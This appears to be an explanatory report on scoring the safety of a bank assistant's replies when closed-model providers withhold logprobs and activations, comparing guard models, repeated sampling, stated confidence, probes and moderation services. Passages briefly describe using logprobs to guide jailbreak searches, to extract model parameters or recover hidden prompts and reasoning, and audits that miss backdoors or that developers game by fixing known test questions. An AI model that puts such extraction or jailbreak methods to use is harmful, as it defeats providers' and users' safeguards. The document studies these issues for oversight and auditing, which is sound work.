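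Logprobs from a hosted model can vary slightly between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks, and the logprobs of the possible next tokens fluctuated around their averages. One cause is that a server processes several customers' requests together, and the other requests slightly affect the arithmetic. Another is that successive requests may go to different hardware. If such a fluctuation reduced the difference between the guard's two label logprobs from 1.5 to 1.4, the score for the reply about savings would rise from 0.18 to 0.20 and cross a threshold of 0.19. If the bank runs the model locally but also groups its requests, they will still affect each other's arithmetic.

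Hosts can also change the model itself, for example by quantising it to save money. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap test for such changes. They send an endpoint the same one-letter prompt several times, request a single token, and average each candidate token's logprob. Later they repeat this and compare the averages *ā* for the *n* tokens that appeared:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*ā*ᵢ(earlier) − *ā*ᵢ(later)|

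To check whether *S* is too large to be chance, the test repeatedly shuffles the earlier and later responses together and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as *S*. If this rarely happens, something about the endpoint has probably changed.

The new test had an area under the ROC curve of 0.915 on 290 modified versions of five open-weight models, compared with 0.878 for a quiz of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for a comparison of written replies. Its lead over the quiz is within the margin of error, but hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the new test, compared with $332 with the quiz.

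Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. They detected 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at one host, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of these changes may have been harmless. Still, each one would be a reason to recheck a guard's threshold. A bank can run this test only on endpoints that return logprobs. A bank that runs the model itself decides when the model changes and can keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

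Running a model locally has a high fixed cost. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes of memory, and those of a guard model with 8 billion take up another 16. The bank pays for this hardware whether or not customers are using it. Suppose a server costs $4 an hour and can generate 1,000 tokens per second. A million tokens would cost about $1.11 if the server were always busy, but about $22 if it were busy 5% of the time. A host that charged $5 per million tokens would be cheaper if the bank's server were busy less than about 22% of the time. This calculation leaves out the cost of staff to maintain the system.

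The bank might also get worse answers, since the strongest general-purpose models are closed. How much this matters depends on the bank's questions. An open-weight model may explain the difference between two savings accounts as well as a closed one does but fail on complicated tax questions. The bank can test both kinds of model before it decides.

### Why providers might withhold probabilities

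None of the documentation explains why these interfaces omit logprobs. OpenAI lists the settings as unsupported, Anthropic lists them as ignored, and the Gemini forum reply says only that their absence is intended. The explanations below are therefore inferences from known risks and from what providers do return.

The best-documented risk is model extraction, the recovery of a model's parameters or design from its outputs. Chauvin and colleagues cite 2024 results from two research teams, led by Carlini and Finlayson, as evidence that logprobs can leak a model's hidden dimension (the length of its activation vectors) and the final layer that turns activations into logits. That layer is a small part of a large model, and a competitor could not use it to run the model. But the results show that even a short list of probabilities can reveal proprietary information.

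Extraction doesn't fully explain the current restrictions. Google introduced logprobs on Vertex AI the year after that research appeared, and OpenAI still seems to return them for some of its newest models. The daily limit that the Gemini 1.5 user encountered could reflect concern about extraction, which takes many queries, or a shortage of computing capacity.

Companies may also restrict logprobs to make distillation harder for competitors. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, and logprobs give the imitating model more to learn from than the chosen words alone. Withholding them would slow competitors down, but they could still train on the text. The companies' documentation does not mention this motive.

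OpenAI's rule seems to have more to do with hidden reasoning, since it depends on whether the model reasons first. OpenAI can return the reasoning tokens in encrypted form, which developers can send back in later requests but cannot read. Anthropic offers a summary of Claude's reasoning through its native interface. Logprobs for the reasoning would reveal the hidden text, because each entry includes the token it describes.

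OpenAI also withholds logprobs for the visible answer, which that argument doesn't directly cover. But an answer's logprobs depend on all the text before it, including the hidden reasoning. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues showing that logprobs can help recover the prompt behind an output. They might also help recover the hidden reasoning and a provider's confidential instructions to the model.

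Another, simpler explanation may be that providers are reducing customers' control over how models generate text. With reasoning on, OpenAI removes the temperature and top-p settings along with logprobs, and Anthropic has restricted the same two settings on its newer models. Anthropic may also want to protect its watermark, a signal in Claude's text that identifies it as machine-written. It warns that text may lack the watermark if a request changes either setting. This might explain the restricted settings, but it doesn't explain the missing logprobs.

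Logprobs can also help attackers. Casper and colleagues list attacks guided by sampling probabilities among the techniques that are impossible with text alone. Someone searching for a jailbreak could use the probabilities to see whether a change in wording made a refusal less likely, even if the model still refused. Withholding logprobs makes this search harder, but it also prevents a bank from using them to detect the attack.

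### How much access outsiders should have

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read replies. One reason they give is that a closed service may combine a language model with input and output filters, and an outsider with black-box access can't study the model and filters separately. If the assistant refuses a question about savings, the bank can't tell whether the model refused or a filter replaced its reply. The bank could then mistake a small change to the filter for a change in the model.

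Their other arguments concern the limits of testing. Testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. Such tests have missed jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with access to gradients can search for failures much more efficiently, and fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that the model doesn't normally show.

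Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection for companies that grant this access. Technical protection would let auditors run their analyses through a programming interface without copying the parameters. Physical protection would have them work in a secure research environment, and legal protection would use existing arrangements for audits in other industries. These proposals address the fear of leaks, which weakens the argument that companies must choose between publishing their weights and returning only text.

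Casper and colleagues report that Google, commenting on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim was also about source code, so it doesn't settle whether auditors should have logprobs or activations.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a more careful case for black-box access, as the minimum every auditor should have. Black-box access doesn't expose trade secrets, and it costs less than deeper inspection, so auditors can repeat their tests often. The same audit works on different systems and still works after the developer changes how it trains a model. Black-box evidence is also easier to attribute to the system. If the assistant recommends an unsuitable fund, the system has plainly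 made that recommendation, whereas a probe that flags the assistant's activations may be wrong.

The paper treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the claim being tested determines how much evidence and access the auditor needs. Suppose a provider claims that its safeguards miss at most 1% of a certain kind of harmful reply. If that is true, an auditor who tests 500 independent examples should expect at most about five misses. Fifteen or more would be very strong evidence against the claim, since that would happen in fewer than one in a thousand audits if the claim were true. The auditor needs only the system's outputs for this test. But if the provider claims that no attacker can get past the safeguards, 500 failed attacks prove little, because an attacker might try something else. Gradients and activations help most in testing this second kind of claim.

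The two papers make different recommendations, but both support giving auditors at least some of the numbers that GPT-6 Astra and Claude's compatibility interface don't return. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that black-box access has blind spots and that auditors will often need to supplement it with other information, including log probabilities.

Neither case automatically extends to a bank. An auditor can spend weeks in a secure room with one model, whereas the bank needs a score for each reply before the customer sees it. The provider may also have thousands of customers like the bank. For live use, the closest equivalent to secure audit access would be a probe that the provider runs for the bank, as long as the bank could test it on its own conversations.

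## What an organisation that relies on a closed model can and cannot do

Without a probe run by its provider, the bank seems worse placed to check its assistant than an organisation that runs an open-weight model. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Some signals that help to classify a reply exist only inside the guarded model.
2. Providers of closed models don't return those signals.
3. No substitute does as well at an acceptable cost.

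If all three claims are true, relying on a closed model makes safety classification worse or more expensive. The claim about providers is mostly right, but there are serious objections to the other two.

### What only the guarded model contains

The bank can download a guard model, run it on text from any source, and use the guard's own logits and activations. Whether a finished reply breaks the bank's rules depends on the words the customer would read. "Yes, this fund is a good place for your savings" is personal advice whether the assistant gave "Yes" a probability of 51% or 99%. A good enough guard could therefore classify the reply correctly from the conversation alone.

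The guarded model's numbers could still help to predict how an unfinished reply will continue, or to detect the model's uncertainty about a fact, such as the fund's annual charge. Reading them also takes very little computation.

Evidence is mixed on whether access to a model's internals helps a guard predict harm from an unfinished reply. In the ProbGuard experiments, a guard that read only the chosen tokens predicted harm almost as well as one that also received the guarded model's probabilities. Huang and colleagues also tested a version that used the guarded model's activations. For Qwen3-8B, its Brier score was 0.089, compared with 0.016 for the text-only guard (lower is better), and it did not work with other models. But the activation version was a probe, while the text-only guard was a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters. In the ForeSight experiments, activations did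 better than Qwen3Guard, which read the text. Activations can therefore help with early warnings, though nobody has shown that they reveal anything about a finished reply that a strong guard couldn't get from the text.

### What providers withhold

Providers withhold activations, and they often withhold logprobs for their most capable models. Researchers treat this as an obstacle. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed because techniques that need a model's internal information can't be applied to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

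Since the bank can still run an open-weight guard, the argument depends on how much it loses by using substitutes.

### A guard on the bank's own servers

With an open-weight guard, the bank can choose whether the guard reasons before giving its verdict, which matters when false alarms must be rare. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (*Reasoning's Razor*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and set the threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of harmless items. It caught 40.0% of harmful items when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first, even though reasoning made it more accurate overall. The bank can also average the scores from the two modes. In a related task, detecting answers that their source documents don't support, the average usually matched or beat the better mode.

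A local guard can also be fast. The judge that Huang and colleagues trained labelled 1,000 replies in 4.9 seconds, while GPT-5 took 2,148 seconds and Gemini 3 Pro took 6,009. The hosted times depend partly on how many requests the researchers sent at once. The local judge also flagged 5.8% of harmless replies, compared with 39.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, though part of that advantage may come from training on labels similar to those in the test.

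The main weakness of a downloaded guard is that its definition of harm may not match the organisation's. Gehrmann and colleagues tested guards on 930 queries that asked for trading suggestions or investment advice, the category closest to the bank's rule. After they added this category to the guards' instructions, ShieldGemma flagged 73% of the queries, Llama Guard 3 flagged 35%, and the original Llama Guard flagged 1%. But the same instructions also made ShieldGemma flag about a third of ordinary business queries. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that the guards' original training limits what new instructions can do.

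The bank could address this weakness directly by retraining an open-weight guard on its own labelled conversations. It would need people to label the conversations, hardware and staff, and it would have to run new calibration tests when the provider changes the assistant.

### Asking a hosted classifier many times

If the bank doesn't want to run a guard model, it can send each reply to a closed model with instructions to answer "safe" or "unsafe". When the service doesn't return log probabilities, the bank can repeat the request and use the share of "unsafe" answers as a score.

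A score estimated from a practical number of calls is imprecise. If the classifier's true probability of answering "unsafe" is *p* = 0.9, 20 samples give a standard error of about 0.07, so the bank often could not distinguish this reply from one with a true probability of 0.8.

Small probabilities are harder still. The chance of seeing at least one "unsafe" verdict in *n* samples is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

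With *p* = 0.01, the bank needs 299 samples for this chance to reach 95%. If it takes only 20 and all of them are "safe", *p* could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence.

Huang and colleagues also use repeated sampling to estimate risk for partial replies, and their estimates show similar errors. The table compares the differences between their estimates and those based on 128 samples with the theoretical error for *p* = 0.9.

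| Samples | Theoretical standard error | Measured error | Safe/unsafe decisions that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.106 | 0.101 | 5.6% |
| 16 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 3.6% |
| 32 | 0.053 | 0.046 | 2.8% |
| 64 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.8% |

The bank could save calls by sampling five verdicts on each reply and continuing only if they disagree. For a reply with a true probability of 0.5, the verdicts would disagree 94% of the time, so the bank would catch most of the very doubtful cases. But for a reply with a true probability of 0.1, all five would agree 59% of the time, nearly always on "safe".

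At GPT-5's average of 2.1 seconds per reply, 20 samples sent one after another would take 43 seconds. Sending them all at once would shorten the wait, but the bank would still pay for 20 calls. More samples also can't correct a classifier that is consistently wrong. If it treats fund recommendations as harmless, all 20 verdicts will probably be "safe".

### Confidence stated in words

A cheaper option is to ask the classifier for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same call. Chegini and colleagues tested this with QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, so they could compare the stated confidence with the label-token score. With reasoning turned off and false positives again limited to 1%, the classifier caught an average of 10.0% of harmful items across nine datasets using the stated confidence, compared with 30.6% using the label-token score.

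The five datasets of replies, which are closest to the bank's task, gave much worse results. The table shows the share of harmful replies caught.

| Dataset | Label-token score, no reasoning | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Label-token score, with reasoning | Stated confidence, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 20.0% | 0% | 7.7% | 0% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
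| SafeRLHF | 7.4% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| WildGuardMix | 21.1% | 0% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| XSTest | 94.9% | 0% | 73.1% | 42.3% |

Chegini and colleagues attribute the failure of the stated confidence to the small number of values that the model states. Suppose the model flags 3% of harmless replies and gives all of them its highest confidence, 95. Any threshold at or below 95 produces too many false alarms, and any higher threshold flags nothing, so the recall is zero. A difference in how the items were ordered does not explain the failure, because the two kinds of score had an average rank correlation above 0.8.

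With reasoning turned on, the averages over all nine datasets were close, at 15.5% for stated confidence and 16.8% for the label-token score. Stated confidence did better on three of the four datasets of prompts. Hidden logprobs may therefore matter less when the classifier reasons first, although the label-token score was better on most of the reply datasets.

In ProbGuard's tests, stated confidence had a lower, and therefore better, Brier score than P(True), a method based on token probabilities, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The Brier score covers the whole range of scores, while Chegini and colleagues looked only at low false positive rates. A bank could reasonably use stated confidence to decide which replies its staff should review first, but it would be a poor basis for blocking replies automatically at a 1% false positive rate.

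The bank can also put a threshold into the instructions. Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. When the model used reasoning, this instruction raised its recall on one dataset of prompts from 21.5% to 40.1% at the same false positive rate. Reasoning with this instruction still did worse overall than answering directly, and telling a model to be 90% certain doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

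### Imitating the closed model

Cui and colleagues tried to estimate a closed model's uncertainty with a small open one. They collected ten answers from the closed model to each of 100 prompts and trained Llama 3 3B to write similar answers. A second small model classified answers as imitations or originals, and training continued until it could no longer distinguish them.

To score a new answer, the imitator reads it and computes its own logits at each token. The method combines two measures of doubt. One measures how widely the logits spread their support over different tokens. The other is high when all the leading logits are low:

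*EU* = *K* / Σₖ (αₖ + 1), with αₖ = max(*z*ₖ, 0)

Here *z*ₖ are the *K* largest logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give 3/36, or 0.08, while logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 3/6, or 0.50, even though both sets produce the same probabilities. The measure therefore needs raw logits, which the bank has for the imitator. The method multiplies the two measures at each token and averages the results for the most doubtful tokens.

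The researchers tested whether the score could identify GPT-4's wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score's area under the ROC curve was 0.808, compared with 0.661 for the best method that samples several answers. But Llama 3 3B reached 0.778 without imitation training, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from having an open model read the answer and scoring its logits. The training added 0.030, about the same as the 0.028 margin reported for the trained model's result, and raised the expected calibration error from 6.4% to 6.9%.

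These results also weaken the claim that the guarded model's own numbers are necessary. For answers by Llama 2 70B, the untrained small model reached 0.780, while the best method based on the large model's own logits reached 0.722. On trivia questions, however, Qwen3-32B's own logits reached 0.752 and the trained imitator's reached 0.694.

The study covers only factual answers. A model can be certain while giving forbidden investment advice, so the score might help the bank find wrong interest rates but not breaches of its rule against such advice. Training the imitator would take about 1,000 answers from the provider, and the bank would need to check that its contract allows it to use them this way.

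### Probing an open model that reads the conversation again

The bank could also run finished conversations through an open-weight model and train a probe on that model's activations. The probe would then classify the closed model's replies using the open-weight model's activations rather than those of the model that wrote them.

No published study appears to have tested this arrangement with replies from a closed model. The closest evidence comes from Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, whose probe on Llama-3.1-8B came close to WildGuard's published result on BeaverTails. BeaverTails is older than Llama 3.1, so other models must have written the replies that the probe judged. A probe can evidently work on text that its host model did not write, although Khatri and colleagues tested general harms rather than investment advice.

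The bank would have to pay to run the second model, but it could check all its rules in a single pass. Whereas ShieldGemma needs a separate call for each policy, a bank with six rules could train six probes and run them all on the same activations at almost no extra cost.

The open model would also stay the same when the provider updated the assistant, so the probes' weights would still match the open model's activations. However, the bank would have to test its probes on the updated assistant's replies, because the style and typical mistakes of those replies might change.

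### Moderation scores from a provider

Some providers offer a separate moderation service. OpenAI's is free but rate-limited. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the service returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. OpenAI also lets developers request these scores together with a generated reply and use them to enforce their own policies.

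A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. A post in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes a warning in older OpenAI documentation against reading the scores as probabilities. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* excluded moderation services from its tests for the same reason. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* claims that the newer scores represent the probability of a policy violation more accurately and will be more consistent across future models.

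Even if that claim is correct, the probability concerns OpenAI's policies, which cover harms such as harassment, violence and sexual content but have no category for investment advice. A score of 0.01 in every category would be accurate for a reply that told a customer to put all their savings into one fund.

The bank can set its own thresholds on these scores but has little guidance. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer asks how to choose a threshold for each category, and another user suggests that OpenAI return the threshold it uses for its own flags. OpenAI warns that custom policies based on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

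### When the provider runs the check

A provider can use signals that it doesn't share. Anthropic does this with its probes, and *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) proposes another method, which trains the model to output a special token when it is writing harmful text. The provider checks for this token and removes it before the reply reaches the user. Users might see the logprobs of ordinary tokens but not those of the special one.

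The paper doesn't recommend the method for models whose weights the user holds, because they could ignore the warning and keep the harmful text. Closed access has the advantage that the provider can enforce the check on everyone, so a small company with no safety staff would get the same protection as a large bank.

Customers don't choose what the provider's check looks for or how sensitive it is. Anthropic's probe, for example, targets weapons. If a provider's cyber safeguards blocked too many of the fraud team's questions about phishing, the bank could complain but could not raise the threshold for blocking.

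Other services divide this control differently. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* explains how customers of Amazon's cloud service can describe a forbidden topic in their own words and have the service check prompts and replies for it. The documented request format lets customers choose whether to block a match or only report it, but it has no setting for a threshold.

| Check | Who writes the policy | Who sets the threshold |
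|---|---|---|
| Open-weight guard or probe run by the bank | The bank | The bank |
| OpenAI's moderation scores | OpenAI | The bank |
| AWS's denied topics | The bank, within AWS's format | AWS |
| Provider's internal probe | The provider | The provider |

### The bank's rule on investment advice

Suppose the bank allows its assistant to explain a fund's charges and risks but not to recommend the fund to a particular customer. A general safety standard may set a different rule. Gehrmann and colleagues note that a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons accepts financial advice if the model adds a disclaimer. The answer "Yes, this fund is a good place for your savings, but this is not financial advice" would meet that standard but break the bank's rule.

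The bank can go beyond such standards, because AWS uses almost exactly this case as its example of a denied topic. AWS's sample definition of "Investment Advice" covers questions as well as recommendations, so it would probably block "Should I move my savings into this fund?" before the assistant could explain anything. The bank could turn off the check on prompts and write a narrower definition for replies, such as "Recommending that a customer buy, sell or hold a specific investment, or judging whether it suits that customer."

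This definition fits within the 200-character limit. The bank could add five sample phrases. AWS advises against exceptions, so the definition shouldn't end with "except general information about funds". AWS offers these checks for a range of language models, but they don't examine the model's reasoning.

The bank should first run the filter in the mode that only reports matches and compare those matches with its own labels. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 replies a day, of which 100 contain personal advice, and the filter catches 80 of those but also flags 3% of the rest. It would then flag 377 replies a day, 80 of them correctly. If staff can review only 200 and the filter provides scores, the bank could send them the 200 highest-scoring replies. If the filter reports only a match or no match, the bank has to choose among the 377 in some other way, or reword the definition and test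 it again.

A local guard or probe could supply the missing scores. The bank could train it on the replies that staff had labelled and a random sample of those the filter had passed, since the filter's matches would not include its misses. The filter could protect customers while the bank collected enough examples.

The bank can also reduce the risk before a reply reaches any classifier. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that limiting the data a system can access may be easier than changing a vendor's model. If the assistant can't look up a customer's savings and investments, it has less information on which to base a personal recommendation, though the customer can still type those details into the chat.

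### Who reports being held back

Most complaints about missing logprobs and activations come from researchers and individual developers, such as the Gemini users who lost access to logprobs. None come from banks or public bodies. The bank Itaú has publicly cited a different problem, hallucinations, as a reason for caution.

In Bloomberg's study, the closest documented case, open-weight guards missed most of the unsafe financial replies, although anyone can read their weights and logits. The study does not describe missing access as the obstacle. The guards had been trained on other kinds of harm, and the guarded systems' own logprobs would not have changed that training. The study covers investment firms, brokers and their technology vendors. Banks may need different categories, according to the study, so a bank would have to write its own definitions and label its own examples whichever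 model it used.
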